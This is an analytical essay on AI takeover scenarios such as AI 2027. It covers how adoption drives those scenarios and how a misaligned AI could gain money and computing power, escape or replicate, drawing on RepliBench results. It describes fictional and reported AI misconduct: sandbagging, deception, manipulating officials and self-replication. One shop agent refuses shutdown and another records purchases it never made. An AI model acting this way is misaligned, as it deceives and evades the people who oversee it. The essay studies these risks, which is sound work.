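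In 2025 and 2026 OpenBrain still needs customers. It releases a model called Agent-1, then a version that costs a tenth as much, and in 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. But its lead over competitors comes from using Agent-1 in its own research, which makes its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes AI as a whole improve only about five times faster.

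From January 2027 the story depends on internal use. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because the safety team finds that it might be able to survive and copy itself if it got out, and partly because the company would rather use it for research. Chinese spies steal it in February, which brings DeepCent much closer to OpenBrain. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI, because experiments need computing power as well as programmers. By June they improve ten times faster, and most human researchers can't contribute anything useful.

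Very few outsiders know about this. OpenBrain agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement defines deployment as external deployment only, so the British are not told.

The first really disruptive public release comes in July 2027, when OpenBrain responds to competitors' strong models with Agent-3-mini. Companies almost stop hiring programmers, and one American in ten, most of them young, considers an AI a close friend. The plot hardly depends on these events, because OpenBrain could still have trained Agent-4 by September with Agent-3's help if it had released nothing that summer.

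### Agent-4's aims go wrong in training

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 by setting huge teams of copies to work on long, difficult tasks and rewarding the ones that succeed. It also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions the training can't distinguish an honest claim from one that only looks honest. Agent-3 does part of the checking, and it has also learned to produce what looks good. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only because he has to. No customer has used Agent-4 or rated its answers, so its misalignment doesn't depend on public adoption.

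The company does find evidence of misalignment. Random changes to a model's parameters normally make it perform worse, but when Agent-3 adds such noise to Agent-4, Agent-4 gets better at some alignment research. This suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to underperform deliberately. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover at odd moments. But the probes are prone to false alarms, so managers can dismiss the evidence as circumstantial.

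By this time Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity, though the company's customers have never heard of Agent-4.

Lifland gives two reasons why the AI wouldn't try to escape. The leading companies own most of the chips, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the models still inside those companies. The AI would also risk getting caught, and people would then unite against it. If it stays, it can first gain control of the company's decisions and then advise the government. He concedes that an AI unable to pass its goals on to its successor might escape anyway, since the company would soon replace it.

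This is a good argument against escaping early, but it makes the scenario depend more on adoption than Sable's story does, because an AI that plans to gain power through the government needs the government to use it.

### The race persuades people to hand over power

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is only two months behind. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests.

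The next stage depends only on adoption by senior government officials. In December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access to Agent-5, and most of them talk to it for hours a day. The public doesn't get it until 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks it is already too late.

In 2028 the story begins to depend on factories. Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, and they accept taking humans out of the loop. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives the usual rules. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following instructions from Agent-5 on their phones and glasses. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves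 their own aims. In 2030, once robots can do everything it needs, the AI created under the treaty kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

New technology usually spreads slowly because thousands of organisations must each decide to adopt it, then retrain their staff and change how they work. In the scenario, a president and a few advisers can decide for a whole country. They don't have to believe the AI is safe, as long as they think losing to China would be worse. The firms in Critch's Production Web give up control for a similar reason, but a government can also suspend the regulations that would have slowed deployment.

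Fear of falling behind explains some of these decisions better than others. In November 2027, China is three months behind and afraid of what its own AI might do, so it offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. He turns down a chance to end the race because he hopes to win it, so fear of falling behind can't be the whole explanation for his choice.

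Later in the scenario, the AIs themselves cause much of the fear. Agent-5 warns American generals about Chinese weapons, while China's AI gives its own government the same warning about America. Neither could do this until officials relied on its advice. Governments therefore have to adopt some AI for ordinary reasons, such as convenience and ambition, before the race can drive further adoption.

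### Both endings build robot armies

"AI 2027" has a second, more hopeful ending in which the committee votes the other way. The two endings differ mainly in what happens inside OpenBrain.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| OpenBrain's next model | Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 | Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read |
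| Research speed-up from AI | About 50-fold in September 2027 and rising | Falls from 70-fold to 20-fold at first |
| Special economic zones | Created in 2028 | Announced in February 2028 |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Expected by the middle of 2028 |
| Result | AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | A small group of Americans controls aligned AI |

The robots arrive sooner in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The Pentagon gets first priority for them, and AI systems steer the negotiations on both sides. The vote about internal use, rather than the race to deploy AI in the physical world, explains why only one ending is fatal, since that race happens in both.

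After voting to slow down, the committee cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and their contradictions give the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can read its reasoning in English and catch it plotting. They use what they learn to train an aligned successor.

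In the slowdown ending, China's government doesn't slow down. It puts the misaligned DeepCent-2 into its military and follows its advice. DeepCent-2 secretly agrees to betray China to the American AI in exchange for resources in space, and around 2030 it helps a drone-assisted coup remove the Communist Party. DeepCent-2 would have been misaligned even if only its developers had used it, but its betrayal depends heavily on its deployment in the military.

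Lifland admits that the Americans are lucky in this ending, because a few months turn out to be enough to solve alignment. The team tried to write a version in which people needed much longer, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic. This shows how heavily the team's pessimism depends on its view of the race, though it doesn't prove that a long slowdown is impossible.

### If deployment outside the company stayed slow

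*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, however slowly cautious institutions move. Hospitals may still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, for example, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In the AI 2027 scenario, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military.

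That is a good reason not to judge adoption only by what hospitals officially buy. It is weaker evidence that generals would give AI control of weapons, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan for mistakes still chooses the treatment.

If AI were just as capable but ordinary firms and consumers hardly used it, the scenario would change very little before 2028. Agent-4 would still become misaligned in training, and Agent-5 would still reach top government officials. OpenBrain would have less money, but that would mainly delay these models.

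Slow adoption by senior officials would disrupt the scenario much more. In December 2027, humans still have a good chance of shutting Agent-5 down if they try. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control, because it predicts that officials will trust Agent-5 too much to use that chance. Officials who had kept Agent-5 out of their offices would find it easier to shut it down. Agent-5 would still control OpenBrain's computers and might try something else, but that scenario would probably be closer to Sable's.

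Officials would have to change quickly to match the timeline in AI 2027. In the scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules are slowing the Defense Department's use of AI in late 2026, and about a year later military leaders can't imagine working without it. Lifland accepts that government would probably adopt AI later than the companies do, but he expects officials to feel pressure once they see colleagues getting far more done with it. That is believable for drafting speeches and analysing intelligence, but handing over command of weapons is a much bigger step.

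In a note on persuasion, the AI Futures Project says the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems too strong, because typical lobbyists win contracts and tax breaks but don't usually gain control of the military. The story is more convincing if Agent-5 is as exceptionally persuasive and useful as AI 2027 describes.

Slow factory construction would have a different effect. AI 2027 acknowledges that industry has more barriers than office work, and its figures for robots are ambitious. The United States makes about a million cars a month. AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of the country's car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month, so at the same rate, making a million robots a month would take as much factory capacity as the entire American car industry. In the slowdown ending, production is due to reach that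 level within about four months. The scenario acknowledges that this would be faster than any past conversion, and relies on superintelligent AI to manage every supplier and worker.

If the factories took ten years instead, the AI would probably wait. Lifland says it would be in no hurry, since the main risk of waiting is that humans might take back control, which it would by then consider very unlikely. Slow factories would postpone extinction but might not return power to people. They would also leave more time for an election, a leak or a rival AI to disrupt the AI's plan, and the AI might be less secure than it thought.

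### The authors have revised their dates

The title has caused some confusion. When the scenario came out, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to reach human level across the board, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they corrected their model, which made its median date for a superhuman AI programmer a year and a half later.

Their estimates have since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was a higher estimate of how fast AI was progressing to longer software tasks. In the summer, the AI Futures Project shortened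 its timelines slightly again and said it felt somewhat more confident in them.

AI 2027 allows nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence. In the August 2026 interview, Lifland gave a median of two years for roughly the same interval, and about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. A slower path gives people longer to notice misalignment and fix it. It also gives governments more time to adopt AI through ordinary purchasing, so the scenario would depend less on a sudden emergency to get AI into ministries and armies.

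He now also thinks several companies are more likely to stay close together in the race. Each would then have less time to use a model secretly before a competitor released something similar, and a government could compare advice from different AIs. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China, and Lifland suspects that a government would trust one company's AI much more than the others.

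In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for avoiding its own scenario. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor reports that under the plan, the United States and China would cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. If both countries trusted the pause, it would help much more than restricting public release, because it would remove the main reason in the scenario for continuing to use a suspect model.

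### How much research AI companies have automated

AI companies have already begun using AI agents to do their own research, as they do in AI 2027. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

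The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, comparable to a very generous salary, although OpenAI presumably pays less for its own models.

These figures count only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers give the agents harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will understate the models' progress. Even so, OpenAI seems to be behind OpenBrain, which has fully automated its coding by March 2027. Agents that fail at more than half of these tasks would have to improve enormously in five months to match that.

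METR's measurements point the same way. AI 2027 started from a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four months, and projected that the doubling would speed up. In the scenario, AI might by March 2027 succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly shorter than four months, but by November 2026 the best public models succeeded only half the time on 27-hour tasks. At METR's rate, they would need just over six more doublings, or about 22 months, to reach the same success rate on tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. That would be in the autumn of 2028, not far from Kokotajlo's revised estimate for the automated coder.

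OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about seven months after OpenBrain gets one in the scenario. It restated that goal in a September 2026 post about how AI was speeding up its research. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post about the dangers of faster progress. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Much as in the scenario, a senior scientist wants the whole industry to slow down while his own company keeps accelerating.

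### Whether countries would race to adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition would make countries so reckless. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI races happen within particular industries, where regulators can deal with them. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the safety leader. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators also stepped in after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, with new rules that interrupted trading when prices moved too sharply.

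They don't think this always works. Social media companies copied TikTok's heavier use of recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the cause and blame the manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to their users. Agent-4's sabotage is more like the social media case, because it leaves no visible damage and even OpenBrain's safety team can't prove it happened.

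Narayanan and Kapoor see even less reason for a race between countries, because accidents mostly harm the country that allowed them, so a government gains little by being careless. They compare this with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not power stations, and fear of accidents held the power industry back. They say talk of a race between the United States and China has been about developing models, and they saw no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly.

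This argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and airlines. But the essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and its discussion of races between countries leaves out cyberattacks. In *AI 2027* the government's first interest in Agent-2 is cyberwarfare, and the generals are the ones who agree to take humans out of the loop. In Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, that part of the story is closer to nuclear weapons than to nuclear power. They also accept that the rhetoric, at least, focuses on a race to develop models, and that race is enough to explain why OpenBrain automates its research.

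Evidence suggests that the American government is keen to adopt AI but finds it difficult. The Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in the scenario. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cites, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The US Tech Force, a new federal programme, aims to hire 1,000 technical specialists a year from 2026 to speed up adoption in the executive branch. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* predicts major benefits from such a programme but also steep challenges.

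A government that has to recruit specialists by the thousand is still adopting AI slowly, as usual. The military contracts count more against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although $800 million is only about 0.1 per cent of the annual defence budget, and buying a model doesn't mean letting it command anything. The evidence for the scenario would be much stronger if commanders began to drop requirements for human approval because they believed China had already done so.

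## How a misaligned AI could get money and computing power: legitimate work or crime

A misaligned AI could get resources by a legitimate route, in which people give it budgets, accounts and authority because it is useful to them, or by an illicit route, in which it obtains these through fraud or theft. Agent-5 and Sable use both routes between them. In *AI 2027*, governments build factories and let Agent-5 run them, so it doesn't need to steal any. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has to escape first, and it gets much of what it needs by creating an emergency.

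Suppose a chain of garden centres gives an AI $2 million a year to do its purchasing. The AI can only do this if the company trusts it and suppliers are willing to deal with it. An accountant can see where the money goes, but not always why the AI spent it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems are currently property and own nothing, so the company can take everything back by changing the passwords. But the budget will probably grow for as long as the AI buys well, and a misaligned AI that behaved well for ten years might control far more than it could have stolen. By then the company might have no employees who knew how to buy plants, in which case it would have to close its shops if it cut off the AI.

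To steal money and computing power, a misaligned AI needs online banking, computers connected to the internet, and some owners with poor security, but it doesn't need anyone to trust AI. Nobody may notice the theft at first, but victims have a strong reason to look for their money, so the more the AI steals, the more people will be investigating. Banks can freeze its accounts and cloud companies can shut down its servers, but it is harder to be sure that they have found every copy of the AI.

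An AI can also combine legitimate work with crime. The purchasing system could embezzle, for example, or an escaped model could take remote jobs under a human name and do them competently. The escaped model would need an online labour market, but not an employer who had chosen to use AI.

### AI agents in charge of shops

A few companies have let AI agents run a business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that Claude ran in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent better software for tracking customers and stock, and made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then rarely had a losing week and expanded to New York and London, though a human still checked every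 purchase.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which reduced discounts by about 80 per cent but tripled the number of refunds. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Employees also convinced the shopkeeper that they had elected a colleague as chief executive. Agents this easy to fool would struggle to keep large sums of money. Anthropic could also correct each mistake quickly, because nobody's living depended on the shop.

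The 2026 trials were more ambitious. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired two full-time workers. The workers are legally employed by Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Early on, the shop had taken in only $2,000 (*When an AI agent opens a new store*). Another of the company's agents made several odd purchases for a café in Stockholm, including 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (relayed by Willison, 2026, in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The café did pass an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

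Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg he doubted that humans could do much better than the agent now running the vending machine. He has a business interest in saying so, but he also admitted that agents do worse as the business gets more complicated. When one of them bought supplies for a conference, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand over to a human. That is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless. It would be much more worrying if the agent disobeyed Andon Labs.

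These agents have been mediocre at running shops so far. But suppliers sold to them and people accepted jobs from them, and a misaligned AI would need little more than that from the rest of society to get money and computing power through legitimate work.

### Would a misaligned AI rather trade than steal?

Matthew Barnett thinks an AI with strange aims would often do best by earning what it wants. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he imagines an AI of roughly human ability whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it stole them, people might catch it and switch it off, and it would get no more. If the law let it own property, it could take a job and buy them. Barnett expects AI like this to arrive before AI that could overpower humanity. He would combine legal rights for AIs with technical controls.

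Salib and Goldstein argue that a company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, so the AI has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act quickly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving human-level AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Because nobody would be left to sue if either side broke a contract forbidding war, they hope instead that billions of small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug, would eventually make peace worth more than victory.

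They give a simple example of why war is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning, then each can expect 40 per cent on average from fighting. Any agreement that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both.

The same calculation is less reassuring when the AI is stronger. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5 per cent of what is at stake. The AI can expect 85.5 per cent from fighting, and people can expect 9.5 per cent. Both sides still prefer a deal, but people could keep at most 14.5 per cent. A critic who replied to Barnett's post similarly argued that bargains between such unequal parties amount to extortion.

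Salib and Goldstein accept that a powerful enough AI would have no reason to cooperate, but they think it would have to be very powerful. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would gain by paying a person $30 an hour to look after its servers, even if it could do that job better itself. They acknowledge that the argument fails if the land or electricity that keeps the person alive is worth more to the AI than the person's work.

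The critic also objected that an AI with legal rights could still commit crimes. In the critic's example, an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If it would lose everything when caught, it would end up with an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its original wealth, so the crime would be profitable on average. The critic thinks that most people never seriously look for such plans because they want to fit in, and that an AI might not share this desire. Barnett replied that people avoid such plans because they usually fail. In this example, the crime stops being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50 per cent, so Barnett's proposal depends heavily on how good people are at detecting crimes by AI.

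Ownership would also make the legitimate route much harder to reverse. The garden-centre chain can take back its budget immediately, but if the AI owned its earnings, somebody would have to go to court to recover them. Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights might help a moderately powerful AI grow into one that nobody could stop. They would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons or political influence. They would also require it to keep records of how it used computing power, and give it no right to copy itself. These rules are sensible, but regulators would have to notice when an AI broke them. Regulators would also have to judge how powerful an AI was before granting it any rights, which METR already found difficult with Mythos 5.

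Even an AI that obeyed every law could do a lot of damage. The online commenter loic asked what would happen if AI systems lawfully bought up farmland for other uses until many people could no longer provide for themselves. That would be very close to the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The hope that trade will keep AIs peaceful depends on adoption. *Give AIs a stake in the future*, which also favours bringing AI systems into existing legal and economic systems, describes a future in which thousands of firms gradually mix human and AI workers. An AI that nobody hires or trades with has no income to lose by stealing. Slow adoption would limit how much an AI could gain lawfully, but it would also remove one of the AI's reasons to obey the law.

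### Tests of the skills an escaped AI would need

An AI that took the illicit route would have to obtain its own parameters, get money and computers, run copies of itself on those computers, and keep the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tests these four abilities separately, with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The institute ran the tests in isolated environments and, where it could, simulated banks, cloud companies and other services.

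| Ability | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
| Getting money and computers | Good at renting computers; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; every model failed the identity check |
| Obtaining its own parameters | Succeeded against simple security but struggled with more realistic defences |
| Running copies on new computers | Succeeded at some parts, but weak overall |
| Keeping the copies running | Struggled to set up anything robust and lasting |

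Black, Stickland and colleagues found that the best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The score is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which makes the results look more alarming than they are. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. An AI attempting a real theft couldn't count on ten tries, because a failed one might alert the owner.

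Models improved quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computers than at running copies of themselves and keeping them going. An escaped model would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

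The AI Security Institute warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could copy itself across the real internet, or that it would try. But the results are well over a year old. At the rate METR measured, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have grown about twentyfold since then, so a model's failures in 2025 are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get into a real company's computers without permission, but paying for their own copies and hiding them for months would be a good deal harder.

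### Karnofsky's argument from the number of copies

An AI that steals enough to run a few copies of itself is still far from able to threaten governments. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) explains how the number of copies could grow. He assumes only that AI can do whatever a human can do remotely from a computer, not that it is much cleverer than people. He asks whether AI systems would win if they attacked humanity together, and sets aside why they would attack.

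Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

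Karnofsky says the danger doesn't strictly require AI to be at work throughout the economy, though he expects companies to put it to work everywhere because that is profitable. Copies of a misaligned AI would mainly need a place where people couldn't switch them off. Human allies could rent property and servers for them, or the copies could appear to do their company's work while using its computers for their own plans.

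A company would pay to run 300 million copies only if they did valuable work, either for customers or in its own research. Running that many therefore depends on user adoption or very heavy internal use.

An escaped copy would start with much less computing power. A high-end AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so on Karnofsky's figures it could run at most ten copies. With secret access to 1,000 chips, the AI could run at most 10,000 copies, about as many as a large company has employees. A group that size could do a lot of harm but couldn't fight the world's armies, so it would have to grow.

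Karnofsky thinks a misaligned AI might gain money and computing power more easily in a world that had deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could rent or break into servers with little competition, recruit a few people and look like an ordinary trading firm.

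As a rough calculation, a chip that rents for $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, or about $1,750 for each of the ten copies of the AI it runs. A copy that could do remote work at a human salary of $50,000 would earn enough to run itself and 27 more. In an economy full of AI workers, competition might push the price of that work down to little more than the cost of the computing, leaving the AI almost nothing to grow with.

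In that respect, low adoption would help an escaped AI. But Karnofsky's slow world still has a vast number of suitable computers, which people are using for something else or not using at all. If adoption were low because few customers wanted AI, there would be fewer of these computers, for the same reason that Sable would have fewer places to run.

### How ordinary AI use could hide a thief

The legitimate route depends on adoption, because an AI can't build up power by managing a budget well unless a company or government gives it one. It doesn't take many adopters, though, since one investment fund could put an AI in charge of more money than a million households would entrust to shopping assistants. The illicit route needs a digital economy, which already exists, and would remain possible even if every business stopped using AI.

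Adoption could still make crime easier. Today a bank might well investigate a customer who never phones, is active at all hours and trades through forty accounts. Its staff could check a hundred automated customers by hand, but not ten million, and an escaped AI could behave just like the others. Luna's employees knew that an AI had hired them. If such hiring became ordinary, workers who got instructions and wages from an AI would have little reason to ask whether it was acting for a company.

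The identity check that every model failed in the spring of 2025 could become easier or harder to pass. The AI Security Institute thought that models without human helpers would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system, though it expected better image generation to help them pass such checks. Banks could weaken the barrier by letting customers' AI agents open accounts with fewer questions, or strengthen it by requiring every agent to have a verified owner who is liable for what it does. Banks have more reason to require this when many of their customers use agents, so wide adoption might eventually make an AI without an owner easier to spot. The risk would probably be greatest before then, when agents were already common but banks had no reliable way to find out who was responsible for them.

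## Many users versus many developers

A bank can more easily find out who is responsible for an AI agent if three companies run all the agents than if anyone can download and modify a model. The number of users doesn't show which is the case. A billion people could use models from three companies, and thousands of people could modify an open-weight model that has few ordinary users.

People who modify a published model count as developers here because they can change what it does. Training a top model from scratch takes enormous computing power, but anyone with the published parameters can train it further on a much smaller budget. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that this lets a model's capabilities keep developing after its release. The original developer has little control over the result.

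More users would bring Christiano's automated economy closer if they handed important decisions to AI, and would speed up gradual disempowerment if they replaced people with it. Having more developers would matter less to either scenario and might reduce the risk. For example, a regulator could compare reports from auditing systems that several companies had trained separately.

The number of developers matters much more for an escape like Sable's. Each additional company able to build a similar system would add another chance of escape. In Byrnes's scenario of cheap, powerful AI, thousands of small teams might be able to build one. More developers can also make a race like the one in *AI 2027* harder to stop, because each has more rivals to worry about.

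### Why more developers make a careless one likelier

Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build AI capable of seeking power effectively, a growing number will be able to, unless somebody actively prevents it. Without substantial coordination, these developers will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. One may be too confident that its system is safe. Another may care more about profit than about harm to others, or work in a country that doesn't hold it liable for that harm. Even if most developers are careful, a larger group is more likely to include one that isn't.

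He suggests an analogy with the "winner's curse". The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most. Similarly, if many developers could deploy much the same dangerous system, the first to do so will probably be one that underestimated the danger.

The risk of a catastrophic failure could grow with the number of developers. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 3 per cent for three developers and 39 per cent for fifty.

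The calculation gives every developer the same risk, which leaves out the differences that worry Carlsmith. Suppose instead that 49 of the fifty developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failure and the last has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of at least one failure is then about 24 per cent. Stopping the careless developer would reduce it to under 5 per cent, a far larger reduction than halving the number of careful ones would achieve.

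A careless developer with a weak model can't cause this kind of catastrophe, so it also matters who has the strongest models. Carlsmith worries that companies could advance faster by spending less on safety, and so end up with the most capable systems. But he notes that responsible developers may attract more money and talent. Drug companies compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulators and courts make carelessness expensive.

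### When developers share the same flaw

Developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes start from the same open-weight model, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Carlsmith points out that the safety of their systems could be correlated even if they never coordinated, for example because alignment turned out to be easy for all of them.

This table gives the chance of at least one failure when each developer's risk is about 1 per cent. In the middle column, half of that risk comes from a flaw in a shared method, which would make every system fail, and the other half is independent between developers.

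| Developers | All risk independent | Half the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 23% | 1% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that any system fails, but they don't reduce the average number of failures. With fifty developers, that average is about half a failure in every column of the table. If all the risk is shared, there is a 99 per cent chance that no system fails and a 1 per cent chance that all fifty do.

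Whether it is better for AIs to fail together or separately depends on the scenario. If a single escape is enough for a takeover, failing together is much better, because most of the time there won't be any failures. But in Christiano's story of systems that fail together after a shock, people could survive the failure of one company's AI by switching to another's, unless every company's AI had the same flaw.

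When one company supplies everybody, a single flaw can affect all of its users. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when an attacker who found one weakness could use it against a huge number of computers. A hospital, its bank and its electricity supplier could all lose service at once because of one faulty model. Having many developers doesn't guarantee protection, since groups that modify the same open-weight model may all keep its flaw.

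### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose parameters are private. The estimated lag was four months overall in May 2026 and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

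Open models may lag further behind closed ones than some tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

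A lag of a few months matters a good deal at the current speed of progress. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months applied to both open-weight and closed models, open-weight models with a four-month lag could complete software tasks a little under half as long as the best closed models could. With a nine-month lag, the tasks would be less than a fifth as long. All these figures compare open-weight models with released closed models, so the lag behind the best internal models is probably longer.

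An open-weight model is therefore unlikely to be the first model capable of a particular kind of harm. But if it turns out to be dangerous, nobody can withdraw the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible and says their safeguards are easier to remove. The AI Security Institute had little need to remove the safeguards from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which occasionally refused to help with a cyber task but complied after a few more attempts. Removable safeguards are mainly a misuse concern, but access to the weights would also let a careless developer undo training meant to keep a model honest.

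### How many organisations can train at the frontier

Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than can use one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as probably the five developers with the most computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a well-funded newcomer could in principle have obtained enough to train a rival model.

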